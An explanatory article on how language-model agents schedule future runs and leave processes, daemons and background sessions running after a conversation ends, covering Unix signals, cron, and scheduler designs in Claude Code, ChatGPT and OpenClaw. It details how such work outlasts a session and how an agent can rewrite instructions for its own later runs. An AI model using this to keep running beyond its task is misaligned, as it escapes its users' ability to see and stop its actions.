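# Scheduled tasks and long-running processes launched by language-model agents

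## What does it mean for an agent's work to outlast its session?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser, or an email account. Its work usually ends when it reports back to the user. But an agent can also schedule a future run of itself, start a web server and leave it serving pages, or keep working in the background after the user closes the window. This is useful for jobs like long software builds and nightly reports, which people don't want to sit and wait for. It also makes it harder to tell when an agent has stopped, because a process or scheduled task it set up may still be restarting servers or sending mail after the conversation is over.

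### The model, the harness and the session

A model alone can do none of this because it "only writes text", as Joshi notes in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026). To act, it needs a harness, which is a program that sends it a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions the reply calls for, sends back the results and repeats until the work is done. The harness also stores the conversation and enforces permissions. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

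A session is one continuing conversation between a user and an agent, made up of turns. A turn begins with a message that starts work and ends when the harness hands control back, perhaps after dozens of tool calls. The harness saves the exchange in a file called the transcript. The context window is the session's working memory. It holds a limited amount of text, including the instructions, the conversation so far, file contents and command output. When the window nears its limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary. A new session starts with a fresh window and no history from earlier conversations, as Anthropic explains in *How Claude Code works*.

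*Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a harness built directly out of operating-system processes. The host, an ordinary program on the user's computer, holds the conversation history and starts the tools. The guest, a model on a provider's servers, keeps no state between calls, so each request has to carry the full context again. Ke calls this a design choice, and a provider could store part of the conversation on its own side, but there would still be no model working on the task between requests. If an agent ends its turn with "I'll keep an eye on it", that message alone doesn't start any monitoring. For anything to happen at three o'clock, either some other program must already be running, or something must send the model a new request at that time.

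A person typing, a timer, or an event such as a finished build can start an agent's turn. Joshi separates watched turns, where a person is there to answer questions, from unwatched ones, and lists "anything that starts a turn when nobody is there" as one of six trust boundaries, the points where input enters the harness from outside its control. An unattended run is a model run that starts or continues with no person present.

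The harness can exit too, and what survives depends on where it was stored. In Ke's scheme, the contents of process memory disappear at exit, environment variables (short named values) survive only as copies in programs the harness started, and files remain. So a "resumed" session is typically a new process that reads an old transcript from disk and puts it into a new request. The conversation can continue from where it stopped even if nothing ran in the meantime.

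### Processes, signals and daemons

Much of what agents leave behind is ordinary software, and whether it survives depends on rules that Unix systems settled decades before language models. (Linux and macOS both follow these rules in the main.)

A process is a running program, identified by a number called its process ID. A process creates another with the `fork` system call and becomes its parent; the new process is its child. When an agent runs a shell command, the harness is usually the parent of the shell, and the shell is the parent of the command. A process group, or job, is a set of processes that a shell handles as a unit. For example, the command `ls | wc`, taken from the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, starts two processes in one group. A shell has at most one job in the foreground, where it can read what the user types. Its other jobs are in the background, where Ctrl-C does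 not reach them.

An agent's session is the conversation. It is unrelated to a Unix session, which is a set of process groups that share a controlling terminal. One agent session may start processes in several Unix sessions.

To stop a process, another process or the system sends it a signal. The Linux manual pages' *signal(7)* lists several dozen, of which three come up constantly with agents:

- **Hang-up** (`SIGHUP`, number 1) goes out when a terminal closes or its controlling process ends. The name dates from terminals on telephone lines.
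- **Terminate** (`SIGTERM`, number 15) is the ordinary request to finish.
- **Kill** (`SIGKILL`, number 9) ends a process without giving it a chance to respond.

By default, `SIGHUP` (hang-up), `SIGTERM` (terminate) and `SIGKILL` all end the process. A program can catch or ignore the first two. For example, a database might catch `SIGTERM` so that it can finish writing its files, and an interactive Bash shell ignores it. No program can catch, block or ignore `SIGKILL`. The sender can signal either a single process or a whole process group, and a signal sent only to the shell does not go to the command that the shell started.

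On Unix systems, closing a program does not by itself close the processes it started. "Termination of a process does not directly terminate its children", according to the standard's text in *_Exit(3p)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual. The children, now called orphaned processes, keep running as before, and the system "re-parents" them, meaning it assigns them a new parent. Historically the new parent was always init, the process with ID 1, which starts first and runs until the machine shuts down. On current Linux it can also be the nearest "subreaper", a process that has registered for the role, according to *_exit(3)* in the Linux manual pages.

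The hang-up signal, `SIGHUP`, often does end child processes, but they don't always receive it. When a terminal's controlling process exits, the system sends `SIGHUP` only to the foreground process group. GNU's *Signals* page for Bash explains that an interactive shell that receives the signal passes it on to all its jobs before exiting. If the user logs out normally, however, Bash sends the signal to its jobs only if the `huponexit` option is on. A user can exempt a job with the command `disown`, or start it under `nohup`, which GNU's *nohup* page describes as making a command "immune to hangups". Whether a program survives the closing of its terminal can therefore depend on how the program was started and how the terminal closed.

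A daemon is a service process, such as a web server or a mail server, designed to run in the background without a terminal. The traditional procedure in the Linux manual pages' *DAEMON(7)* has fifteen steps, and its core is to orphan the process deliberately. The program forks a child, which calls `setsid` to detach from the terminal and open a new Unix session. The child then forks again and exits, leaving the grandchild with init as its parent. On newer Linux systems, an init program named `systemd` makes these steps unnecessary by reading a service file from disk and starting the daemon itself, at boot, on a timer or in response to an event.

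Cron, the Unix scheduler, is itself a daemon. Each user can have a crontab, a file on disk that lists commands and when to run them. The Linux manual page *crontab(5)* gives the format of an entry as five fields, for minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, followed by a command. Every minute cron compares the entries with the clock and runs those that match, under the account of the crontab's owner. An entry that begins with `0 22 * * 1-5` runs at 10 p.m. on weekdays, and one with `@reboot` in place of the five fields runs once after each restart. Many agent tools have borrowed the five-field notation for their own schedulers. The notation has no field for the year or an end date, so a cron entry recurs until someone removes it or some other rule stops it.

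### Three kinds of lasting work

Suppose a user tells an agent at 1 p.m., "make sure the site stays up this afternoon", and then goes to a meeting. The agent can comply in at least three quite different ways. We can tell them apart by what will be running at 3 p.m.

A scheduled task is a stored instruction that starts a model run at a set time, at an interval or when an event occurs. For example, an agent stores the prompt "Request the home page; if it fails, read the server log, fix the fault and report" with the schedule `*/10 13-17 * * *`, which means every ten minutes from 1:00 to 5:50 p.m. At 1:10 the scheduler finds the task due, and the harness builds a request around the stored prompt. The model calls a tool that fetches the page, the page loads, the model writes a line reporting this, and the run ends. No model runs again until 1:20. By evening the schedule has started 29 runs, and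 each can apply some judgement. If the page loads but displays a database error, the model may well notice.

The schedule matches every afternoon, not just this one. Even if the agent filled in the date, `*/10 13-17 4 12 *`, the task would run on the fourth of December every year. It will stop after this afternoon, as the user intended, only if its last run deletes it, the harness has a rule that expires it, or the user remembers to remove it.

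An agent's schedule can be kept in an open session, on the user's machine or in the provider's cloud. In late 2026 Claude Code's session-scoped tasks, which Anthropic recommends for quick polling, fire only while the program is open and idle. A line in the user's crontab can instead start the harness afresh each time, which requires cron, a working harness and a machine that is switched on, but no open conversation. If the provider keeps the schedule in its cloud, the user's computer isn't needed. But a prompt that opens a new session has only its own wording and whatever files or notes the session can read, while one that fires inside the original conversation arrives with everything the user said earlier. If the user mentioned at noon that the site would go down at four for maintenance, a prompt stored for a new session should include that information.

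**The agent can leave a plain program running with no model in it.** It writes a short script that requests the page, runs the restart command if the request fails, sleeps for a minute, and repeats. It starts the script as a background process and ends its turn. Anthropic, comparing ways to run work in parallel, writes that such a command "doesn't spawn an agent". At three o'clock the loop is running without a model. The loop costs almost nothing to run and checks ten times as often as the schedule did. It is also rigid. It counts a database error that arrives with a success code as a healthy page, and if the restarts are breaking the site, it will keep restarting it.

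The operating system runs the script as a process. Its survival depends on the machine staying up and no fatal signal reaching it, and hardly at all on the agent. The user could delete the transcript and cancel the subscription, and the provider could retire the model, and the loop would still restart the server once a minute whenever the page failed. If the agent didn't give the script a stopping time, it keeps running after six o'clock. Restarting the machine ends the process, but if the agent also installed the script as a daemon or added a crontab line for it, the operating system uses that file on disk to start it again.

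**The agent session itself can continue in the background.** The user moves the conversation out of the terminal and the agent keeps working on it. Claude Code does this through agent view, which was a research preview in late 2026. Anthropic describes a separate supervisor process that runs each session without a terminal and keeps its state on disk, so the user can close the shell and come back later. A cloud session does the same on the provider's machines. Of the three arrangements, this one keeps the most context. The agent still has the noon remark about maintenance in its history, unless a summary has dropped it, and it can stop to ask the user a question.

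Like any other session, however, a background session goes idle once its turn ends, because the model does nothing between calls. To watch the site for five hours, the agent must either hold one turn open, say with a command that sleeps for ten minutes between checks, or end the turn and rely on something to start the next. Joshi weighs the same choice for background commands. If the turn stays open, the person sees "working" for an hour and cannot tell why. The more common approach is to end the turn and begin a new one when a notice arrives that the command has finished. A background session meant to last all afternoon will therefore probably rely on a timer or a script as well.

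Where each version lives largely decides what can interrupt it:

| How the agent watches the site | Where it lives | The user closes the terminal | The user's machine restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule inside an open session | The harness program | Stops firing | Stops firing until someone resumes the session |
| Crontab line that starts the harness | A file on disk | Keeps firing | Fires again once cron is running |
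| Schedule in the provider's cloud | The provider's servers | Keeps firing | Keeps firing |
| Script as a background process | The operating system's process list | Depends on the hang-up signal | Ends |
| The same script as a daemon | A service file and a process | Keeps running | Starts again, if set to start at boot |
| Background session on the machine | A supervisor process and files on disk | Continues | Stops; the user has to recover it |
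| Cloud session | The provider's servers | Continues | Continues |

If the user shuts the laptop lid and the machine sleeps, none of the local versions checks the site. Processes resume when the machine wakes, but the afternoon's checks may have a gap that no one notices until later.

Real setups mix these. A crontab line can start a plain script or an agent, and the two lines look much alike. A simple script can watch the page and call the model only when the page fails, which is arguably the best way to meet the user's request. A scheduled run is also a full agent run with tools, so it can start background processes of its own. Suppose the 2:40 run finds the site down, restarts the server and starts a small monitoring loop. At six the user deletes the scheduled task. No more model runs will start, but the loop keeps running because it is a separate process and deleting the schedule sends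 it no signal.

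## How does an assistant schedule its own future runs?

A language model doesn't run between requests, so if a user says "check the build again at four", the model has to pass the instruction to another program that can act at that time. It usually does this with a tool call containing a time and a prompt. At four, the other program sends the prompt to the model, much as if the user had just typed it. Products differ mainly in which program handles the scheduling and how much of the earlier conversation the new run can access.

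### From reminders to event triggers

OpenAI introduced scheduled tasks in ChatGPT in January 2025. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's device and exchanges messages with the owner through chat apps, had its first commit in November 2025, according to Willison (2026). On April 14, 2026, Anthropic introduced routines so that developers who wanted Claude Code to work overnight no longer had to manage their own cron jobs and servers. *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes a routine as a saved prompt that runs in Anthropic's cloud on a schedule, on a call from another program, or in response to an event. By November 2026, Anthropic had renamed routines "scheduled tasks".

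On June 9, 2026, Anthropic added schedules to Claude Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents that other companies build. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) lists some early uses. Teams at Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce group, have agents turn a spreadsheet into a report or slide deck every week or month. Ando, a startup that automates hiring and sales work, has agents watch channels for proposed next steps and follow up when they are due.

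By November 2026, a ChatGPT task could also start when an email arrived instead of at a set time, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

### Claude Code's session scheduler

A developer can schedule a repeated check in Claude Code by typing `/loop 10m check whether the deployment has finished`. In the version that Anthropic documented in November 2026, Claude Code turns the interval into a cron expression and stores it with the prompt, using a tool called CronCreate. Each task has an eight-character ID, so the model can later find it with CronList and cancel it with CronDelete. The developer can also ask in ordinary words. For example, asking for a reminder at three creates a task that runs once and then deletes itself.

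Cron notation can't express every interval. Its smallest unit is a minute, so Claude Code rounds seconds up. It also can't express an even seven-minute interval, because `*/7` matches minutes 0, 7, 14 and so on up to 56, then 0 again, only four minutes later. Claude Code replaces such an interval with the nearest one that fits, and the model reports the choice.

The harness checks for due tasks every second and queues their prompts at low priority. It sends a queued prompt only between turns. If a task falls due while the model is half an hour into rewriting a module, its prompt waits for the turn to end. If the task falls due three times during that wait, it fires only once. The harness then adds the prompt to the end of the same conversation.

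Anthropic also designed Claude Code to run most tasks slightly before or after their scheduled time. People tend to choose round hours, and if every session's nine o'clock task ran at nine, many requests would reach the servers at once. Claude Code therefore delays a recurring task by up to half the time between its runs, with a maximum delay of 30 minutes. If the runs are evenly spaced, the delay is the same each time, so a daily task set for 9:00 might always run at 9:26. A one-off task set for the hour or half hour runs up to 90 seconds early, but one set for any other time, such as 9:03, runs on time.

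Tasks that run every five minutes are an exception. Claude Code starts each of these runs 15 seconds sooner because the provider can reuse its work on the unchanged part of a prompt for five minutes, and a run exactly five minutes after the last would just miss that window. Since version 2.1.299, the terminal shows when a task will next run, including the offset.

If the developer doesn't specify an interval, the model chooses a delay between one minute and one hour after each iteration, and Claude Code prints the delay and the model's reason for it. The model may wait a minute or two while a build is finishing, then most of an hour once a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) has no new activity. The same loop could therefore run anywhere from 24 to well over a thousand times a day.

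Unlike a fixed schedule, which recurs until something stops it, the self-paced loop continues only as long as the model schedules the next iteration each time. When the job is done, the model can call the ScheduleWakeup tool with a stop flag to cancel the pending wake-up. If an iteration ends with neither a new delay nor a stop, Claude Code schedules one fallback wake-up about 20 minutes later, and ends the loop if that iteration doesn't reschedule either. This seems a sensible default, because an oversight leads to at most one extra run.

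A developer who types `/loop` alone also leaves the choice of work to the model. Under the built-in prompt, the model first continues unfinished work from the conversation, then handles review comments, failed tests and merge conflicts on the current pull request, and, if nothing else is pending, looks for bugs and code to simplify. The prompt rules out other new work and permits irreversible actions, such as pushing or deleting, only where they continue something already authorised in the transcript. Because there is nearly always more code to simplify, a loop started this way may have no obvious end point. The developer can replace the built-in prompt with a file, `loop.md`, and Claude Code applies any edit to that file at the next iteration.

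Closing Claude Code stops all of these runs. When the developer resumes the conversation, Claude Code restores tasks made with CronCreate, except recurring ones that have expired and one-off ones whose time has passed. It doesn't restore a self-paced loop. Restoring tasks may be a fairly new feature, since a table that Anthropic published in April 2026 listed session schedules as not surviving a restart. In installations that don't download feature settings from Anthropic, if the user asks to keep a task, Claude Code saves it to a file in the project folder. The task runs only in the folder where the user created it, so copying the file to another folder doesn't start a second set of runs.

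### ChatGPT's tasks

A ChatGPT task belongs to a conversation in the user's account. The user can create a task by filling in a form on the Scheduled page or by asking in a chat. In OpenAI's example, the user writes "Let me know when my package is delivered," and ChatGPT creates an hourly check of the user's Gmail, labelled Package Delivery Watch. The user didn't specify a time, an interval or a mailbox.

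Package Delivery Watch is a monitoring task. Each run checks for a change and notifies the user only if it finds something relevant. A run can use information from earlier runs, which a reminder doesn't need. The task stops once its end condition is met, presumably when the package is delivered. An ordinary recurring task, such as a birthday reminder, can have its end set to "never".

The user receives results in the conversation and, depending on settings, as a push notification or an email. Even a run that finds nothing to post uses a model in the background and can count against the plan's allowance. In November 2026, paid plans allowed runs as often as once an hour at exact times, while free accounts got at most one run a day, in a loose window such as "morning". A task created inside a ChatGPT project can't open the files stored in that project.

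Event-triggered tasks start when something happens in a Gmail, Slack or GitHub account, rather than at a set time. The user connects the account, then describes the event and the action ChatGPT should take. OpenAI describes these tasks as webhook-based, meaning that the other service notifies ChatGPT of events. If a notice matches the stored condition, ChatGPT starts a run with the stored prompt. The condition might be a new email from a particular sender, a message in a Slack channel that includes ChatGPT, or activity on a pull request. ChatGPT may group several events together.

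Running a task in response to an event instead of on a schedule changes who controls the timing. The owner of an hourly task can work out in advance how many times it will run next week. If a task runs on every new email, anyone who knows the address can trigger a run, up to the platform's cap.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has its own automations, which run in Codex and are separate from ChatGPT's tasks.

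### OpenClaw's heartbeat and cron jobs

A reminder schedules a particular task for a set time. With OpenClaw's heartbeat, the harness instead wakes the agent at regular intervals and has it look for anything that needs attention.

The Gateway, a process that stays running on the owner's machine, wakes the agent. As OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* described it in July 2026, the Gateway sent a message to the agent's main session every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. It instructed the agent to read a file named `HEARTBEAT.md`, follow it strictly and leave old tasks from earlier chats alone. If nothing needed attention, the agent was to reply `HEARTBEAT_OK`. The Gateway dropped that reply if it came with no more than 300 characters of other text, so the owner didn't see it, though the transcript could still contain the exchange.

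`HEARTBEAT.md` was a short checklist. In OpenClaw's example, the agent scans the inboxes for urgent messages and, if it gets stuck on a task, notes what is missing so that it can ask someone later. The file could also hold checks with their own intervals, such as email every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours. Of these checks, the Gateway gave the model only those that were due, and it made no model call if none were.

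It also made no call if the file contained only headings and blank lines. If the file did not exist, however, the heartbeat went ahead and the model decided what to do, so deleting the checklist would not have quieted the agent.

Because the checklist was an ordinary file in the agent's workspace, the agent could edit it. If an owner asked in chat for a daily calendar check, the agent would add a line. For owners who wanted the agent to update the checklist without being asked, OpenClaw suggested a standing instruction to replace it with a better one if it became stale. With that instruction in its prompt, the agent could write and revise part of the instructions for its own later runs at any half-hourly wake-up.

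In August 2026, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes announced that OpenClaw no longer read `HEARTBEAT.md` at runtime and that heartbeat schedules were now kept with the product's other automations. The checklist became a database entry called the "scratch". According to the October 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the agent can replace the whole scratch during a heartbeat with the same tool it uses to report its findings, so it can still rewrite its checklist. The new default prompt directs recurring work into separate scheduled jobs.

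Heartbeats can use many tokens (the units in which models process text) because each is a full agent turn. OpenClaw estimates that a run uses about 100,000 tokens if it carries the whole conversation, and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts in a fresh session. At one run every half hour, with none skipped, that comes to about 4.8 million tokens a day in the first case and at most 240,000 in the second. However, a fresh session doesn't include earlier conversation, such as what the owner said that morning.

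By December 2026 the heartbeat had almost completely merged into the general scheduler. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes a migration command that converts old heartbeats into ordinary jobs that the owner can edit or delete. Such a job might repeat every 30 minutes between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., wait until the agent is idle, and skip the model call when its scratch is empty.

OpenClaw has had scheduled jobs, which it calls cron jobs, alongside its heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, from July 2026, describes four contexts for a job. It can post a reminder to the main session, start a fresh session for every run, stay attached to the conversation in which someone created it, or return to a named session that builds up its own history. A named session suits work such as a daily team summary that refers back to the previous day's. A job can also run a shell command without calling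 a model. The result can go to a chat channel or a web address, or not be sent at all.

Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* makes the same distinction for another agent, Hermes. Its heartbeat adds a message to the current conversation whenever the session is idle and the interval has passed, while each cron run starts in a new session.

By December, OpenClaw's schedule types included one that fires when a watched command exits and another that fires when a long-running command prints new lines. For recurring jobs, the owner can also let the model choose when to check next. During a run, the model proposes a delay, such as 30 minutes, and OpenClaw silently adjusts it if it falls outside that job's limits. If the run fails, OpenClaw discards the proposal. Claude Code uses the same range, one minute to one hour, for every self-paced loop, so OpenClaw gives the owner finer control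 if the owner sets the limits carefully.

### Schedules that need no open session

Anthropic also offers schedules that normally start a new session for each run, so no conversation has to stay open.

In one version, the Claude Code desktop app checks its schedule every minute and starts a fresh session when a task is due, according to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop* as it stood in April 2026. Tasks run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Each task starts after a fixed delay of up to ten minutes from its scheduled time. The run uses the user's local files in their current state, including unfinished edits, unless the user gives it a separate copy of the repository. The prompt is stored in a text file on disk, and changes to it take effect at the next run, but the timing is stored elsewhere.

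Anthropic's servers start cloud tasks on schedule, even when the user's laptop is shut. In the November 2026 version, each run normally opens a new session and makes a fresh copy of the chosen repositories, so it cannot access work that exists only on the user's machine. Anthropic tells users to write self-contained prompts that state explicitly what counts as success.

Cloud tasks run at most once an hour, and one set for exactly 9:00 can start several minutes late. If no time zone is specified, `0 9 * * *` means 9 a.m. local time in the session scheduler but 9 a.m. UTC in the cloud. If a team in California moves a morning check to the cloud without changing the expression, the check will run at 1 or 2 a.m. their time.

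Cloud tasks can also start without a schedule. For example, a monitoring system can start a run to investigate an alert by sending a request with the alert's text to the task's own web address. Claude Code labels that text as untrusted data, and the model ignores any instructions in it unless the saved prompt overrides this. GitHub events can also start runs. Each event starts a separate session, so two updates to the same pull request produce two runs that share no conversation.

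A cloud run may produce a new code branch, a pull request or a Slack message, and the full session appears in the task's history. The history marks a run as successful if its session ended without a reported failure, even if the network blocked a request or the model couldn't finish the work. Only the transcript shows those problems, so a nightly job could fail for weeks while every run is marked successful.

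Managed Agents is aimed at companies that build on Anthropic's API. According to Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, the customer's software submits a cron expression, a time zone and an opening message, and Anthropic returns the next few firing times as confirmation. At each firing, Anthropic tries to start a new session within about ten seconds of the scheduled time and records the attempt whether or not the session starts. This is the closest of Anthropic's designs to traditional cron.

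### What happens to missed runs

Suppose a laptop is closed for six days and misses six runs of a daily task. One late run is enough if the task checks whether a website is up, but the owner may want all six if it summarizes each day's sales. A scheduler can't easily distinguish these cases, and the products below run the missed task either once or not at all.

| Scheduler | Runs that fell due while it was not running |
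|---|---|
| Claude Code session task (November 2026) | Skipped; the next regular run follows after the user resumes the session |
| Claude Code self-paced loop (November 2026) | The loop ends, and the user has to restart it |
| Claude Code desktop task (April 2026) | One catch-up run, for the latest time missed in the past seven days |
| OpenClaw agent job (December 2026) | Rescheduled after startup instead of run at once |

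Other desktop products follow the catch-up rule with small variations. When the user reopens Snowflake's desktop app for its CoCo agent, the app executes the latest missed run of each automation and discards the older ones. Raycast runs a missed automation once at the next launch, however long ago it was due.

When a scheduler catches up on a missed run, a prompt written for the morning may run at night. In Anthropic's example, a code review scheduled for 9 a.m. starts at 11 p.m. because the computer was asleep all day. Anthropic suggests handling this in the prompt, for example by telling the model to skip the review after 5 p.m. and post a summary of what was missed. That works only if whoever wrote the prompt anticipated the delay.

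Cloud schedulers can miss runs even though they don't sleep. If the user's GitHub connection lapses, Claude Code's cloud tasks skip their runs for up to 72 hours and then turn off. Anthropic also drops GitHub events beyond an hourly cap. Managed Agents records a run as failed if it hits the limit on new sessions, and tries again only at the next scheduled time. It also doesn't make up runs skipped while the owner had the schedule paused.

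Clock changes cause a similar but smaller problem. When the clocks go forward, 2:30 a.m. may not exist, and when they go back, 1:30 a.m. happens twice. Anthropic skips jobs set for a missing time and runs jobs set for a repeated time twice. It advises owners to avoid scheduling jobs between 1 and 3 a.m. or to use UTC. OpenClaw also skips missing times, but runs jobs set for a repeated time only once. A second run hardly matters for a job that writes a report, but it could for one that pays invoices.

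An interrupted run is harder to handle than one that never started. For example, the Gateway might restart when an agent has sent four of ten emails. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, current in December 2026, OpenClaw retries a timed agent job once if the interruption came before the job delivered its result. The new run starts with an instruction to reconcile the earlier work before continuing. OpenClaw doesn't automatically replay shell commands or jobs that may already have delivered something. It also doesn't guarantee that each action happens exactly once, and it probably couldn't, because the record of the four sent emails is on a mail server that the scheduler doesn't control.

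### Who decides that a schedule should exist?

In the simplest case, the user sets the schedule by typing `/loop 10m` or picking "weekdays at nine" from a menu, and the model at most translates it into cron notation.

Users often decide only part of the schedule. One user asked to be told about a package delivery, and ChatGPT chose the hourly interval and the source to check. In a self-paced loop, the user approves the loop once and the model then sets the time of every later run. The users did ask for these schedules, but no one could tell from the original request how many runs would follow.

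OpenClaw's agent can also offer to make a job recurring if the owner has asked for much the same thing several times. The model recognizes the repetition from the conversation, following guidance in its prompt, without a separate detector. It first checks existing jobs for a duplicate, then proposes the task and its timing to the owner in a plain sentence. It creates the job only after the owner agrees, and runs it once immediately so that the owner can see real output. If this test fails, it removes the job.

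OpenClaw has the agent create the job already switched on, arguing that this is safer. If a job that is on fails, it records its errors and notifies its owner, while a job left off, waiting for a confirmation that never comes, doesn't run, reports nothing, and doesn't appear in the default list. This is a good argument for jobs like a morning summary, but it's weaker where the first run can do damage, because the test is a real run that delivers its result.

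A schedule can also come from another person. ChatGPT users can share a task as a link that contains its title, instructions and timing. Whoever accepts it gets a separate copy, which runs with that person's permissions and connected apps. If the original owner deletes the link, the copies stay.

Some schedules come from the platform. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a task named "Weekly finances update", so users can receive updates they did not set up. OpenAI says people who already used the feature may get a one-time notification when the task appears. They can pause or delete it like any other task. As of October 2026, OpenClaw's heartbeat was also a platform schedule, on by default and listed as a system-owned job. If the owner had set up a chat address for the agent's alerts and left the heartbeat settings alone, the agent woke every half hour, or every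 hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. Without such an address, OpenClaw skipped the wake-up and the agent did not run.

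## How do coding agents start and keep track of background commands and servers?

Much of what a coding agent leaves running is ordinary software that contains no model. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a web page and check that it loads. The agent edits the code and runs `npm run dev`, which starts a development server, a program that serves the unfinished site on the developer's machine. Most commands finish and return their output, but a development server runs until something stops it. If the harness waits for it to finish, the model gets no result and never opens the page.

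A time limit keeps an agent from waiting indefinitely for a server command to finish, but it usually kills the server too. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an early version of OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, that gave every command a fixed time limit. Development servers always reached the limit, and OpenDev killed them. The model could instead start a background job by adding `&` to the shell command, but then the harness may have no record of the process. Harnesses for coding agents therefore tend to have their own tools that start a command in the background, give the model an ID for it and save its output for later.

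### Moving a command to the background

As of December 2026, the model in Claude Code can set a flag, `run_in_background`, on a shell command. Claude Code then starts the command and immediately returns a task ID, so the model can continue with other work. The user can also press Ctrl+B to move a running command to the background. Docker Agent, Docker's agent program, has a separate tool for running commands in the background, `run_background_job`, according to Docker's *Background Jobs Tool*.

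The flag helps only if the model predicts that a command won't return soon, so harnesses also have a fallback. In Claude Code, the fallback is a timeout, which is two minutes by default and which the model can raise to as much as ten. When the time runs out, Claude Code moves the command to the background instead of stopping it, and gives the model the task ID and the path of the output file. However, it stops commands that begin with `sleep`.

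By default, OpenClaw returns a handle for a command that is still running after ten seconds, according to its *Background exec and process tool*, current in December 2026. OpenDev instead compares each command with 16 text patterns for common server frameworks and starts any match in the background, even if the model asked for the foreground.

A pattern list works immediately but misses any server its author didn't think of. A timeout catches every server, but with Claude Code's timeout this means two idle minutes. A ten-second timeout shortens the wait, but many ordinary test runs take longer than that, and the model then gets a handle instead of a result. OpenClaw's `awaitResults` option avoids this by keeping the call open until the command finishes.

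### Task IDs, saved output and killing a task

When the coding agent OpenDev moves a command to the background, it creates a record with a seven-character ID and opens an output file. It writes the command's startup output to the file, and a thread then copies new output there. The command runs in a pseudo-terminal, a software imitation of a terminal window, because some programs hold back their output when they aren't writing to a terminal. Bui found that without a pseudo-terminal, such programs showed nothing until they exited.

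A background task's record starts with the status "running", which changes to "completed", "failed" or "killed". The model has separate tools to list all background tasks with their process IDs, status and running time, to read the last 100 lines of a task's output, and to kill a task. The list is useful in long conversations, where a summary of older material could drop an ID that the model needs later.

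To kill a task, OpenDev sends the terminate signal to the whole process group, waits five seconds, and sends the kill signal if anything is still running. Signaling the whole group matters because a development server often starts helpers, such as a program that watches the source files for changes.

OpenDev also kills a command after 60 seconds without output, or after 600 seconds in any case. A server with no visitors can easily print nothing for a minute, so these limits presumably apply only to foreground commands. Bui credits the idle limit with solving the server problem, but the patterns that move servers to the background are probably the main solution.

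Harnesses differ widely in how much output they save. Claude Code writes output to a file and kills the command if the file passes 5 GB. Docker Agent keeps up to 10 MB per job. OpenClaw keeps 200,000 characters per command in memory by default, and the records of at most 50 finished commands. A server that logs every request could exceed the smaller limits. The line explaining a crash could then be missing, or be the only part of the log saved, depending on which end the harness cuts.

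### Polling, notices and watches

With a task ID, the model can poll by calling a status tool repeatedly until the command is done. Each check uses another model call, and polling fails if the status is wrong, because the model has little other evidence that the command has finished. In a bug report on Google's AI developer forum, one user reported an intermittent fault in which the status tool kept returning "RUNNING" for commands that had finished. The agent would poll for five to ten minutes or more, until the user cancelled the call and pasted in the output by hand. Some commands were listed as running for over six hours.

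Alternatively, the harness can watch the process and notify the model when it exits. Docker Agent has an optional setting called recall that adds a job's output to the agent's conversation when the job finishes. Docker recommends it for builds and test suites but advises against it for servers, which should run until someone stops them. OpenClaw starts a new model turn with the exit code, the duration and the last 2,000 characters of output. If several commands finish while an earlier notice is still being handled, OpenClaw combines their results into one turn.

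An agent running a server usually needs to know about events while the server is up, such as an error in the log. An exit notice doesn't help with this, because it arrives only after the server has crashed or someone has stopped it. With Claude Code's Monitor tool, the model writes a small script, for example one that follows the log and prints only the lines containing "error", and Claude Code passes each printed line to the model as it appears. Monitor can also listen to a service that sends out events itself.

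Every Monitor watch has a deadline. In December 2026 the default was 5 minutes and the maximum was 30 minutes, or 10 in a one-shot run, where Claude Code receives a single prompt and exits when it is done. When the deadline passes, the watch ends and the model gets one notice so that it can start another watch. To watch a site from one o'clock to six, the model would need at least ten watches. If it doesn't start a new one when the last one ends, the monitoring stops.

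### What should a harness guarantee?

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi tries to state such requirements in a form that a programmer can test. It has 30 "cards", each covering one design decision, the options, a condition that should always hold, and a test for it. Card T5, on tool results and long-running tools, requires every result to be non-empty and of limited length, with the full output still available, and every call to return to the model within its timeout. If the command is still running by then, the harness must either kill it and say so in the result, or move it to the background and track it until the harness can report that the command has ended.

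Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, failed the timeout requirement. Joshi ran a command in Crewroom's one-shot mode with a three-second limit. Crewroom reported that the command had timed out, but the command ran to completion and held the turn open for 45 seconds. A false report like this can do more damage than a slow command, because the model may well retry a command that is still running and, for example, send customers the same invoice twice.

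The cards list other ways to lose track of a process. If the connection drops just after a model's reply starts a command, the harness discards the broken reply and requests a new one, but the command keeps running under an ID the model never received. The Stop button is also difficult to implement correctly. According to the card, it should kill the current turn's processes and leave background work from earlier turns running, so the harness has to track which turn started each process. Joshi's evidence comes mostly from one harness, which Joshi built and tested alone, but these failures don't seem specific to it.

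Claude Code can also lose track of a command if a user sends the whole conversation to the background while the command is running. It usually waits about ten seconds for the command to finish, then stops it and moves the conversation. Anthropic warns that the model then has no record that the command started, so it may run the command again. To keep the command running, the user can press Ctrl+B before the conversation moves to turn the command into a background command.

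### When the harness ends a background command

In Claude Code, how long a background command can run depends on which agent started it and whether a person is present. A command started from the main conversation keeps running after the model's final answer. A command started by a foreground subagent, a helper that the main agent waits for, stops when the subagent's run ends. As of December 2026, commands had no time limit in a local session with a person present. In unattended sessions, such as cloud sessions, the limit was 30 minutes by default and two hours at most, unless the owner raised these limits. In a one-shot run with a plain text prompt, the default was 10 minutes.

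When a command reaches its time limit, Claude Code stops it and gives the model the reason, and the model can restart it with a longer limit. Version 2.1.285 introduced these limits for all sessions, and version 2.1.288 exempted attended sessions.

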